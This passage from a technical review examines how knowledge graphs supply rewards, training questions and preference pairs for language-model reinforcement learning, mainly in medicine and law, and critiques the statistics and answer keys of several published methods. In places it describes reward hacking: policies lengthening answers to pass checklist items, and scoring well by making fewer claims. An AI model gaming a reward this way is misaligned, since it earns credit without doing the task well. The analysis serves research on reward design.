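Checking the answer alone adds almost 9 points to SFT, most of the 11.3 points gained when the path term is also used. The path term alone works nearly as well. This may be because the path also contains the entities behind the right answer, so responses that mention the path's words also tend to choose the right option.

"All rewards" adds two terms. One measures how many words the reasoning shares with an explanation by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other rewards signs of orderly thought, such as numbered lists and the word "therefore". This combination scored more than 15 points below SFT alone.

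Adding the path term to the 0.1 or −1 answer term raises accuracy by 2.66 points, or about 98 questions. To see whether luck in the choice of test questions could explain this, we can use the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 3,675 questions, the standard error is 0.63 points for the better model's score and 0.67 for the other's. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.92 points, so the gain is 2.9 standard errors, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 4.5 points. The true error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions. The choice of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

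This calculation leaves out chance differences between models trained with the same reward. The table seems to report one run per reward, and one of its comparisons is hard to explain without such differences. With the 1 or 0 answer term, adding the path term lowers accuracy by 11.4 points instead of raising it. Kansal and Jha attribute the difference to the heavier penalty for wrong answers, but GRPO cancels most of that penalty.

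Suppose the policy writes one right and one wrong answer to a question. Rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of 1 and −1. Rewards of 0.1 and −1 have a mean of −0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so the advantages are also 1 and −1. Once we add the path term, the two schemes differ only in how many more points an answer gets for being right than for being wrong, which is 1 in the first and 1.1 in the second. This rarely matters because Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question, so the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their total rewards.

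Given the published constants, the two combined rewards should train the policy in almost the same way, yet the resulting models differ by 14 points. Either training with the combined reward is unstable, or the runs differed in a way the paper does not describe. The two answer-only runs, which GRPO should treat identically, agree closely, at 79.46% and 79.54%. The discrepancy therefore seems to arise when the path and answer terms are combined, which is also where the 2.66-point gain appears.

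In the runs without SFT, adding the path term to the answer term lowered accuracy at all three training sizes, by 1.9 points with 5,000 questions, 3.3 with 10,000 and 1.8 with 24,660. Altogether, it lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons. The fifth, where accuracy rose, used the setting that Kansal and Jha chose for the 14B model, but they did not test the answer term alone on that model. Several runs of each reward would show whether the gain is real, but for now the evidence that the path term helps is weak.

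### Training and testing on one graph

Most test questions share at least one triple with a training question, but only 1% contain a chain of three triples from the training set. The final model scored 82.0% on questions that share no triple and 78.4% on those that share three, so memorised triples do not explain its accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the same graph supplies the training questions, the reward and the answer key for the test. If the graph contains a wrong link, the policy learns it, earns reward for mentioning it and is marked correct for test answers based on it. The test measures agreement with the graph, which is the same as medical accuracy only where the graph and the questions built from it are right.

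In one sample question that shows the risk, a patient has an intestinal tumour, low antibody levels and normal levels of complement, a group of proteins that help fight infection. According to the answer key, the patient is losing antibodies through the gut because of diarrhoea and overactive complement. Overactivity usually uses up complement proteins, so a physician could reasonably object to that answer.

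The shared source also affects comparisons with other models. The 14B model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, on the longer paths, but those two models had not trained on questions from this graph. The 14B model may also have learned patterns in how the questions and options are worded. Shuffling the wrong options lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points, but shuffling doesn't change their wording.

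QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on similar questions, is a fairer comparison. With a majority vote over 16 answers, the 14B model was 9.4 points ahead at the hardest of five difficulty levels, one or two points ahead at the middle three and 2.5 points behind at the easiest. This is better evidence of an advantage on hard questions, although the two models differ in more than their reward. Testing the models on questions written by physicians would show how much of this advantage carries over to medicine outside the graph.

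### Checking claims instead of words

A reward that checks whole claims can distinguish a true statement from a false one that uses the same words. *Lung-R1* does this with a graph of lung disease that has 59,038 entries and 164,308 links, each with a type and a direction. For an answer with at least one claim and one reasoning step, the reward is

$$R = 0.50\,\frac{s}{5} + 0.25\,\frac{N_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{part}}}{N_{\text{claim}}} + 0.25\,\frac{N_{\text{valid}}}{N_{\text{step}}}$$

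Here $s$ is the score from 0 to 5 for agreement with the reference diagnosis. The second term is the share of medical claims that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support. The third is the share of steps between entries that have a valid relation in the right direction. "Fever causes enteritis" would fail this last check but earn full credit for its words under the previous formula.

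Suppose the diagnosis scores 4, the graph fully supports two of four claims and partly supports a third, and two of three steps are valid. The three terms are then 0.40, 0.16 and 0.17, for a total of about 0.72. Because the last two terms are shares, a policy can score well by making only a few safe claims.

A program can look up a triple, but it can't easily find the claims in a paragraph or decide that one is partly supported. *Lung-R1* uses prompts to extract the claims, so a language model helps check the reasoning. The paper does not say which model this is, or which model scores the diagnosis during training. In the final evaluation, five judge models score the diagnosis on the same scale.

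The reward had little effect on diagnosis. The 14B model averaged 4.3575 out of 5 on 300 hospital cases after SFT and 4.3583 after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on 250 multiple-choice questions rose by 0.4 percentage points, or one question. Its score on open questions about lung disease improved slightly more, from 4.30 to 4.42.

SFT had already brought most of the improvement, mainly through hospital records. On the hospital cases, the 7B model's score fell from 3.70 to 3.49 after SFT on questions from the graph. It rose to 4.26 with SFT on hospital records alone and to 4.35 with both. A language model had used the graph's links to write an explanation for each case in the hospital records, so the graph contributed to that data too. In this project, the graph seems to have been more useful for writing training examples than for scoring answers.

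### Rewarding graph queries

*KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026) lets the policy look up facts while it reasons. Whenever the policy writes an entity's name between two search markers, a program finds that entity in the graph and inserts relevant triples into the text. The policy can then search for an entity named in those triples, which lets it follow a path one hop at a time.

They first showed Qwen2.5-7B 500 examples of how to search, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 questions about general facts in the Freebase and Wikidata graphs. The reward has four parts. For each part, the last column of the table shows how much accuracy drops on average over eight test sets when training leaves it out.

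| Part of the reward | Value | What determines it | Average drop without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph queries | 0.5 for one, 0.8 for two or more | Number of queries | 0.4 |
| Format | 0 or 0.5 | Position of the required markers | 0.5 |
| Reasoning | Between 0 and 1 | Score from Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0 |
| Answer | 0 or 1 | Llama-3.2-3B, which compares it with a reference answer | 7.9 |

None of these parts compares the reasoning with the graph. The query reward is $\min(0.5n, 0.8)$ for $n$ queries, so a search that finds nothing useful gets the same reward as one that finds the needed fact. This reward encourages the policy to use the graph, while a language model judges whether the policy reasoned well with what it found.

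In Wang and Yu's figures, removing the answer reward hurts more than removing the reasoning reward on all eight test sets, although they write that removing the reasoning reward hurts most on most of them. When they replaced the reference answers with GPT-4o's judgments from its own knowledge, average accuracy fell by 5.0 points, so those judgments recovered just over a third of the accuracy that the answer reward adds.

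The policy trained with the whole method still beat one trained only by SFT on every test set, by 3.4 to 9.2 points, when both could search the graph. This supports using reinforcement learning to teach a model to use a graph, but most of the benefit depends on knowing the right answers.

### Scores from a model trained on paths

A graph can also supply examples of good reasoning, from which a separate model learns to score new reasoning. *OCEAN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled paths from Wikidata5M, a large graph of general knowledge. GPT-4 rewrote each path as a short piece of reasoning, wrote questions that the path should answer and then tried to answer them. A small language model learned to write the same kind of text, with more weight on the paths for which GPT-4 answered correctly. According to the preprint (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), this small model was GPT2-Medium, a model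 from 2019, trained on 6,000 question-answer pairs.

The method then scores the policy's reasoning by *inverse propensity scoring*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from records of what an older one did. If the new policy is twice as likely to make a recorded choice, the result of that choice counts double. In *OCEAN*, every choice is a token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the estimate is the average over the recorded reasoning of

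$$\frac{\pi(v)}{\lambda(v)}\,\log \rho(v)$$

As before, $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the starting model. The term $\lambda$ is the graph model's probability for tokens that name an entity or relation, and the starting model's probability for all other tokens. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average.

Suppose the policy and the starting model both give a disease name a probability of 0.5, so the logarithm is −0.69. If the graph model also gives 0.5, the name contributes −0.69 to the average. If it gives 0.05, the contribution is −6.9. Training therefore pushes the policy away from names to which the graph model gives a low probability at that point. GPT2-Medium's probabilities effectively score each name, and GPT-4 selected the data GPT2-Medium was trained on, although no language model writes a verdict on the reasoning.

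Wu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Such a proof normally requires $\lambda$ to describe the model that produced the records. In their experiments, the language models they were training wrote the reasoning, but $\lambda$ comes partly from the graph model, so the guarantee may not apply.

Another weakness of the formula is that the policy can raise the average by making every recorded token less likely, including the ones the graph supports, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. A higher estimate therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning improved. For example, on three tests of multi-hop questions, the estimate rose for all four models, but accuracy rose in only 10 of 20 comparisons and changed by −0.03 points on average. On science and biomedical questions, accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average.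 The method was still much safer than SFT on the correct answers, which cut Llama-3's accuracy on one multi-hop test from 33% to 8%.

*DPRM* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) also trains models on paths, but uses pairs of true and false ones. A language model with 32 billion parameters writes a true path from the question to its known answer, and a false path with a wrong entity, a wrong relation or a break in the chain. These pairs are preference labels from an AI, although the graph and the known answer limit its choices. A reward model $\pi_G$ then learns to give true paths a higher reward than false ones, using the same kind of loss as RLHF.

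The labels cover whole paths, but the reward for a path can be split into steps. It is the logarithm of how much more likely the path is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model, multiplied by a constant $\gamma$. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its triples, so the logarithm becomes a sum with one term per triple:

$$r_t = \gamma \log \frac{\pi_G(p_t \mid Q, p_1, \ldots, p_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_t \mid Q, p_1, \ldots, p_{t-1})}$$

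Here $Q$ is the question and $p_t$ is the triple at step $t$. With $\gamma$ at 0.05, a triple twice as likely under the trained model earns 0.035, and one half as likely earns −0.035. The step rewards are mathematically guaranteed to add up to the reward for the path, but a false path may not lose its reward at the step where the error is.

A second reward model scores reasoning written in ordinary sentences in the same way. Each model also trains on the other's pairs, which a language model converts from paths to sentences or from sentences to paths. Without this exchange, the F1 score, which balances missing answers against wrong ones, fell from 59.9% to 54.2% on Complex WebQuestions, whose questions need up to four hops. The converted paths contain relations that the original graph lacks, such as "marry". Wang and colleagues regard this as useful variety, but it also means that part of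 the path model's training data no longer comes from the graph.

*DPRM* uses reward models to guide a frozen language model, whereas the other methods train a policy. The language model proposes eight candidates for the next triple, and the path model picks the one with the highest reward. The language model then proposes eight candidates for the next sentence, and the second reward model picks one. This repeats up to four times before the language model gives its final answer. Because this process doesn't improve the language model itself, every new question needs the graph and both reward models.

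On Complex WebQuestions, a correct answer appeared in the output 73.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier method. However, the final prompt includes an instruction to give "as many answers as possible", and one correct answer among several wrong ones still counts as a success. F1, which penalises wrong answers, rose only from 59.4% to 59.9%. Choosing steps with the path model alone gave an F1 of 42.8%, compared with 35.7% for the best of five reward models with no training on graph paths.

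## How can a knowledge graph supply training questions and preference pairs?

A developer can also use a graph before training to produce questions with an answer key. The reward then comes from checking the policy's answer against the key, so no program has to query the graph during training. But a language model has to turn the triples into readable questions, and in fields without a good graph it also has to extract the triples from text. Either step can put wrong answers into the key.

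### Questions from UMLS paths

*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) introduced ICD-Bench, the test used in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*. Its graph combines the disease part of UMLS with DrugBank, a drug database. To make a training question, a program picks a starting entity, favouring those it has used least, and follows one to three randomly chosen links without visiting any entity twice. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the path to write a patient case with one correct option and three wrong ones. After a format check, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out the reasoning, with the path in its prompt.

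Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, then check whether the answer follows from the case and the path, and whether the path supports every claim in the reasoning. A question stays in the set only if both approve it. This produced 24,000 training questions.

ICD-Bench went through the same checks. Each disease category has 245 questions, of which 100 need two hops, 100 need three, 30 need four and 15 need five. Training uses paths of at most three hops because Dedhia and colleagues found that longer paths often joined facts with little connection. They kept the coherent longer paths for the test, although the five-hop question about steroids described above suggests that some weak ones remained.

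The checks do not guarantee that the answer comes from the graph. One published path runs from a rare disease that fills the lungs with tiny stones to pulmonary hypertension, and then to its treatment, nitric oxide. The resulting question is about the best therapy, but nitric oxide is not among the options, and the answer marked correct is the drug sildenafil. Gemini must have supplied that answer from its training. The model that writes the questions is also one of the two judges, so it may well approve its own mistakes.

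Dedhia and colleagues used the questions for SFT on QwQ-32B, which produced QwQ-Med-3. It scored 10–20% higher than other open models on ICD-Bench, but the gains on outside tests were much smaller. With one answer per question, it beat QwQ-32B by 5.0 percentage points on PubMedQA, 1.8 on MedMCQA and 0.2 on the medical part of MMLU, but scored 2.9 points lower on MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions. The average gain was 1.0 point, or 0.4 when both models took a majority vote over several answers.

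Dedhia and colleagues argue that the outside tests mostly measure recall, whereas ICD-Bench requires a model to combine facts. That may explain part of the difference, but a model that had learned many new medical facts should also do better at recall. Much of the gain on ICD-Bench therefore probably comes from learning this graph and this style of question.

### Questions from ordinary text

Most fields have no graph like UMLS. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, start from 21 to 38 megabytes of text each on agriculture, law and medicine. In their method, K2V, Qwen2.5-72B extracts the triples. Suppose the text says: "Rotavirus infection causes enteritis. Adenovirus infection causes tonsillitis or enteritis. Both illnesses bring on a fever." A correct extraction gives five triples:

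- rotavirus infection, causes, enteritis
- adenovirus infection, causes, tonsillitis
- adenovirus infection, causes, enteritis
- enteritis, causes, fever
- tonsillitis, causes, fever

K2V samples a chain of two triples, such as "rotavirus infection causes enteritis" and "enteritis causes fever", and hides one of the three entities at random. A language model turns the chain into a passage with a blank for the hidden entity: "Rotavirus infection causes ____, which brings on a fever." A program then compares the policy's answer with the hidden name, "enteritis". An exact comparison would reject "gastroenteritis", which many doctors would write.

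The answer key can also be too narrow, even when the extraction is perfect. "Adenovirus infection causes ____, which brings on a fever" has two right answers, but if the chain ran through tonsillitis, only "tonsillitis" earns the reward. K2V's real questions are longer and describe the entities, which helps to single out one answer but sometimes gives it away. For example, one question asks for the gene that encodes the "transient receptor potential cation channel, subfamily V, member 4", and the answer, TRPV4, is the abbreviation of that name.

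### Counting the reasoning only when the answer is right

K2V also rewards reasoning. For each question, Qwen2.5-72B writes a checklist based on general criteria that Yuan and colleagues adapted from the marking guides of American Advanced Placement exams. During training, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B decides whether the policy's reasoning satisfies each item. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6a + a\,p$$

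where $a$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of checklist items that the reasoning passes. The format term is worth up to 0.75. A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.75, while a right one in perfect format earns between 6.75 and 7.75. Multiplying $p$ by $a$ is called *answer gating*, because good marks for reasoning count only if the answer is right.

The policy trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. If a group of four responses, all in perfect format, has two right answers with checklist pass rates of 1 and 0.5 and two wrong ones, the advantages are 1.07, 0.92, −1.00 and −1.00, so the checklist makes little difference. If all four are right and their pass rates are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The checklist matters most on questions the policy already answers correctly, where an answer check alone would make every advantage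 zero.

Without the gate, the checklist would also decide the advantages when every answer in the group is wrong. Training would then favour the wrong answer with the most convincing reasoning. The results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent, fit this explanation:

| Training | SeedBench (agriculture) | LawBench (law) | MedQA (medicine) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 62.8 | 43.3 | 78.5 | 61.5 |
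| No checklist | 61.6 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 58.5 |
| Checklist without the gate | 53.4 | 35.1 | 72.2 | 53.5 |
| Checklist only, no answer reward | 43.5 | 36.9 | 66.9 | 49.1 |
| SFT on the same questions | 41.4 | 31.0 | 54.1 | 42.2 |

The gated checklist adds 3 points on average, but an ungated one is 5 points worse than no checklist. Removing the gate also lowered the score on all five tests of general reasoning and mathematics. The policy had learned to write longer answers, which satisfy more items. In the run with no answer reward, its answers kept growing until the computers ran out of memory after about 500 steps. The SFT result is a weak comparison because that model was trained to imitate short answers with no reasoning.

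The size of the answer reward matters much less. Varying it between 2 and 10 changed the scores on these three tests by at most 2.5 points, which is expected because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group.

### How good are the checklists?

Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3-235B rate 10,000 checklists from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.37 for relevance, 4.29 for how clearly the items could be verified, and 4.60 for covering the necessary steps. These scores show only that one Qwen model gives high ratings to checklists written by another, and the judge used during training is also a Qwen model.

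The published checklists look less useful than the scores suggest. Of the seven items on the checklist for the TRPV4 question, four check for facts that the question already contains, such as the gene's place on chromosome 12, and one checks for the answer itself. The last two require clear writing and no speculation. A policy could pass nearly all of them by filling in the blank and paraphrasing the question, without showing how it found the answer. This may also be why longer answers scored so well.

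### K2V's results

Yuan and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the four models' mean accuracy in per cent, calculated from the published averages for each field.

| Method | Agriculture | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 61.3 | 54.9 | 67.5 |
| Dedhia and colleagues' pipeline, rebuilt | 64.4 | 53.7 | 65.3 |
| Synthetic Data RL | 66.3 | 54.8 | 69.3 |
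| K2V | 69.0 | 57.9 | 71.8 |

K2V had the highest average for every model in every field. Its lead over the instruction-tuned models in agriculture comes mostly from SeedBench, a crop science test, where it gained 16 points on average. Unlike the instruction-tuned models, the K2V models had trained on questions from texts about rice.

Synthetic Data RL is a better comparison because it also uses the texts. A language model writes its questions from a task description and retrieved passages, without a graph. K2V leads it by about 2.5 to 3 points, but the questions may account for only part of this, because K2V also uses a checklist and the descriptions of the rival methods mention none. On the three specialised tests, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.9% with Synthetic Data RL, 58.5% with K2V's questions alone and 61.5% with the checklist added. If the rivals trained without checklists,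 about a third of K2V's lead on these tests comes from its questions.

The rebuilt version of Dedhia and colleagues' pipeline omits important parts of the original. It uses an automatically extracted graph, starts its paths from at most 1,000 entities and checks only the format of the questions. In one question, a farmer wants to improve nitrogen fixation in rice fields. The options include a soybean nodulation factor, but the answer marked correct is an enzyme from rat neurons. The original's two judge models might have removed this question, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well the full pipeline would do with UMLS.

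Answer keys can also be wrong when questions are written without a graph. A sample question from Synthetic Data RL asks for the word for a *decrease* in the ability to smell and gives "anosmia" as the answer. Anosmia is a complete loss of smell, so a model that gave the correct word, "hyposmia", would receive no reward.

K2V depends on the policy having some initial ability. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B averaged only 15% in law after training, compared with 47% for the instruction-tuned version. The size of the model that writes the data seems less important. Using Qwen2.5-7B instead of the 72B model for the whole pipeline lowered the mean score on the three specialised tests by 1.4 points. With the larger model, producing the data took 282 hours on one H100 chip, including 201 hours to build the graphs.

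### Errors in extraction

Two PhD students checked 200 entities and 200 relations from K2V's graphs against the source text and found that 97% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations agreed with it. If the errors are independent, about 9% of two-relation chains contain at least one relation that the text does not support.

This check could not reveal facts that the extraction had missed, so Yuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to estimate the graphs' coverage of a sample of passages. The estimate was 67% of the entities and 73% of the relations. It is rough, because the same model had done the extraction, but it suggests that missing relations are more common than false ones. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes extraction by language models as too unreliable for rigorous work in specialised fields.

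Suppose the model misses the triple "adenovirus infection, causes, enteritis" in the example. K2V can still generate the question "What does adenovirus infection cause?" with "tonsillitis" as the answer key. A policy that answers "enteritis" agrees with the source text but gets neither the answer reward nor the checklist reward. The gate normally keeps the policy from learning to defend wrong answers, but here it also removes the reward for sound reasoning.

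### Preference pairs from court opinions

A graph can supply both the right and wrong answers in a preference pair, so no judge is needed to rank them. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Thomson* when training Thomson Reuters' models for law, tax and journalism. They start from an *ontology*, a fixed schema of the types of things a document can mention and the relations between them. For a court opinion, the types include facts, issues and legal rules, and the relations include "addresses", which links a rule to an issue.

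A language model fills in the schema for each document. A program then picks one entity and follows a fixed set of links to collect the material for the question and its correct answers. Entities that the program did not collect, but that have the same type as the correct answers, become the rejected answers. Finally, the method turns the question material and both sets of answers into text.

With the five triples above, the program might start at rotavirus infection and ask which disease it causes. It would use "enteritis" as the preferred answer and "tonsillitis", the only other disease in the graph, as the rejected one. For adenovirus infection, it would collect both diseases as correct answers, which avoids K2V's problem with an answer key that lists only one name. But if the extraction misses the link from adenovirus infection to enteritis, the program would reject "enteritis", and training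 would make a correct answer less likely.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is which rules matter in deciding whether prosecutors have qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials, for their actions during an investigation. The prosecutors allegedly told police not to test DNA and later coerced witnesses. The program collects two rules that the opinion links directly to this issue, the test for qualified immunity and the standard that a complaint must meet. It also collects a third rule, which gives prosecutors absolute immunity for their work in court but not for investigations. The opinion discusses that rule under a different issue but applies it to the same facts.

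The rejected answer lists two other rules from the opinion, about when a city is liable for its policies and when district attorneys share the state's immunity. The court used both rules, so the pair trains the model to pick the rules relevant to a question. The model could learn this without getting better at telling true rules from false ones.

The rule on absolute immunity counts as correct only because of its links to the facts. If the language model missed those links, the program could put the rule among the rejected answers, even though it explains why the case depends on qualified immunity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that the rejected answers are wrong only "up to extraction error".

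### Training on the pairs

The policy learns from these pairs through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO applies the reward-model loss from RLHF directly to the policy, replacing the reward with how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the starting model does. Chen and colleagues' version is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)]\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_w), \qquad h(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

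Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $|y|$ the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by $|y|$ reduces the influence of length, which helps when one list of rules is longer than the other.

The second term trains the policy to imitate the preferred answer, with a weight $\alpha$ that differs between datasets. The first term depends only on the difference between the two answers, so by itself it would allow the policy to lower its loss while making the correct answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer became even less likely.

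In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) turned triples into preference pairs and found that DPO on these pairs worked better with an added loss for predicting the true statement as ordinary text. They trained three base models. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, DPO alone lowered accuracy for all three, for example from 16% to 13% for Qwen3-8B. The text loss without DPO raised that model to 39%, and combining the two raised it to 49%. On a second test, made from Wikidata, DPO alone raised accuracy, but the combination again scored highest for every model.

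The effect of Thomson's ontology pairs is harder to judge. After the training stage that included them, scores rose by 4.7% in legal reasoning and 5.6% in legal summarisation, but fell by 2.9% in general coding. That stage also used pairs about mathematics, science, safety and other languages, and questions made from documents without an ontology, so the gains cannot be attributed to the graphs.

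### Choosing the wrong answers

A policy learns little from graph-derived pairs if it can spot the wrong answer without knowing the subject. For *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) made 2,244 pairs from Ukrainian court decisions by replacing a correct citation with a false one. After DPO, a small Qwen model preferred the correct version in 99.7% of validation pairs. However, about a quarter of the false citations had article numbers above 9000, which do not exist in any Ukrainian code, and about half named a code from an unrelated area of law. The model passed 95% within 30 of 339 training steps. Ovcharov concludes that the score does not show that the model learned which law governs a dispute.

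Thomson's rejected rules come from the same opinion as the correct ones, so style and vocabulary are weaker clues to which rule is correct. Liu and colleagues use the model itself to generate difficult wrong answers. They give it the head and relation of a triple, collect its most probable completions, remove the tail recorded in the graph and use the others as rejected answers. This directs training at the model's actual mistakes, but it also makes facts missing from the graph more harmful. If the graph links adenovirus infection only to tonsillitis, a model that has learned the link to enteritis will give enteritis a high probability, and the method will train the model to reject this correct answer.

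## What happens when the graph is incomplete or wrong?

If a graph links adenovirus infection only to tonsillitis, most of the rewards described so far give a policy no credit for the equally correct answer "enteritis". They make the *closed-world assumption* that a statement missing from the graph is false, or at least irrelevant. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing statement is unknown.

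*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small graph that lists Poland as Marie Curie's only country of citizenship. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world program answers "no" and an open-world program answers "unknown". The closed-world answer happens to be right, but the same program would also answer "no" for France, where she was a citizen.

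### How each assumption scores a true claim

Suppose an answer makes four true claims and the graph contains three of them. Part of the reward in *Lung-R1* is a closed-world score, the share of claims that the graph supports, which here is 3/4. An open-world version would leave the fourth claim out of the count and give 3/3. A shorter answer with only the three listed claims gets full marks under both versions, so only the closed-world score trains the policy to drop the fourth claim.

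Under the open-world version, a policy could add any number of false claims without losing reward, because false claims are usually missing from the graph too. The graph can seldom be used to rule them out, since most graphs store only relationships that hold and have no way to record that migraine does not cause diarrhoea.

Razniewski and colleagues describe a compromise called the *partial completeness assumption*. If the graph lists at least one object for a subject and a relation, the program treats that list as complete. If the graph lists none, the program makes no assumption about completeness. This works very well for relations with one or few answers, such as a person's place of birth. It fails for adenovirus, because the graph lists only one illness, tonsillitis, so the program would wrongly reject enteritis. A safer option is for experts to mark the lists they know to be complete,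 so that a reward can penalise a claim's absence from the graph only for those lists.

A policy can also look elsewhere when the graph has no answer. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) trains a policy with one reward for retrieving the correct answer from the graph and another for finding it through a web search. This helps the policy cope with gaps in the graph, but both rewards still require a known answer.

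*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) gives an idea of how often the closed-world assumption goes wrong. It used Wikidata to check 76 facts that a language model had supplied for an expert system, and only 36 matched. A closed-world reward would have treated the other 40 as false. Of those, 26 failed because the checking program had looked up the wrong entry, 13 were not in Wikidata, and one used a relation that the program could not check. With the correct entries, 60 of the 62 facts that Wikidata covered were right.

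The other check concerns relations between genes and observable traits. A program had labelled them by *distant supervision*, marking a relation true if a database listed it and false otherwise. It marked 729 of the 2,389 relations as true and 1,660 as false. According to *A hybrid approach toward biomedical relation extraction training corpora*, a domain expert marked 1,281 as true and only 343 as false, and excluded 765. At least 552 of the program's "false" labels were therefore wrong by the expert's standard.

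### Five kinds of error

Missing facts are only one way for a graph to mislead a reward:

| Error | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The graph lacks "enteritis, causes, diarrhoea" | A correct answer loses reward |
| False fact | The graph contains "rhinitis, causes, diarrhoea" | A wrong answer gains reward |
| Outdated fact | The graph still lists a treatment that doctors have abandoned | Old advice earns more than current advice |
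| Failed entity linking | The program reads "cold" as a sensation instead of an infection | The score comes from the wrong entries, even if the graph is perfect |
| Lost context | The graph contains "aspirin, treats, fever" | Advice suitable for adults earns reward for a child |

The aspirin triple is generally true, but doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with viral infections because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. A triple can't record this exception unless the graph's designers add a field for it.

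Even the large medical collections are missing many facts. *Semantic Deep Learning* looked up 569 candidate pairs of a disease and a treatment in the 2019 UMLS table of relations and found only 68 (12%). Some candidates may not have been real treatments, so this figure doesn't measure completeness, but it suggests that UMLS covers the names of treatments much better than their links to diseases.

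*Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology* examines the part of SNOMED CT that covers eye and vision findings. It reports missing links for 42 of 96 concepts from the area where the researchers expected the most gaps, and for 24 of 96 from the rest. Links from a specific concept to a more general one can be missing too. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* describes a program that proposed 982 such links for SNOMED CT. Reviewers checked a sample of 150 and confirmed 118. One of these links places accidental nitrous oxide poisoning under accidental poisoning by a gaseous anaesthetic. Without that link, a reward based on paths through the graph could fail to connect the two concepts.

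A knowledge graph can contain false facts. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* reports older audits that found errors in 6.8% to 15.4% of SNOMED CT concepts, depending on the hierarchy and on how many concepts share the same structure. The audits counted concepts with errors rather than false triples, and the editors have since corrected some of the errors.

The error rate in graphs extracted by language models depends heavily on the source text. In *MEDAKA* (2025), people checked 3,549 triples from drug leaflets and judged 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% incorrect. For clinical guidelines, *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) reports that 859 of 1,888 labelled triples were incorrect. Even in the class that its scoring method rated highest, only 47.6% were correct. The researchers may have chosen their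 samples differently, but guidelines are also full of conditions, such as the stage of a disease, that are easy to lose in extraction.

The size of the extracting model matters too. *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to compare extracted triples with the source text on four general-knowledge collections. With Qwen2.5-7B, 95% to 99% of the triples were correct, and they covered 91% to 95% of the facts. With the 3-billion-parameter version, 84% to 94% were correct, and they covered 79% to 91% of the facts. Training the smaller model with a reward for useful graphs raised all its figures to between 93% and 98%.

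**Outdated facts.** *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generated 354 questions from Wikidata and specialist databases, and reviewers found 86 of them faulty. Stale or incorrect data caused 30 of the faults. Of those 30, 22 were among the 104 questions about finance, where company figures change every quarter. A graph of symptoms should go out of date more slowly than one of company accounts, but treatment guidelines also change.

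Entity linking can fail by matching a name to the wrong entry. One of the 26 failures in the Wikidata check was a search for Shakespeare's *Hamlet* that returned the 1948 film. Medical vocabularies are hard to match even by hand. In *Ontologizing health systems data at scale*, experts approved 73.9% of 2,000 manual links between entries for medical conditions in different vocabularies, and 82 of 116 links for drug ingredients.

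A knowledge graph can omit context that a statement needs. Wikidata statements can carry qualifiers, such as dates, but *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites an estimate that over a million statements, or 0.24%, belong to lists of several values and lack a required qualifier. A language model can also lose context when it turns a triple into text. In seven of Lee and colleagues' biochemistry questions, the model changed a compound "found in" an organism to one "produced by" it.

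Checking triples automatically before training could remove some of these errors. The agent in *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) checks a triple against the rest of the graph, Wikipedia and the web. It was right 93.6% of the time on Wikidata triples, half of which the team had deliberately falsified. The published accuracy and recall imply that it rejects about 11% of true triples and accepts about 2% of false ones. Real graphs contain a far smaller share of false triples, which makes them harder to clean. In a graph with 950 true triples and 50 false ones, removing everything the agent rejects would eliminate 49 false triples but also about 104 true ones, leaving new gaps. Ma and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to a human curator.

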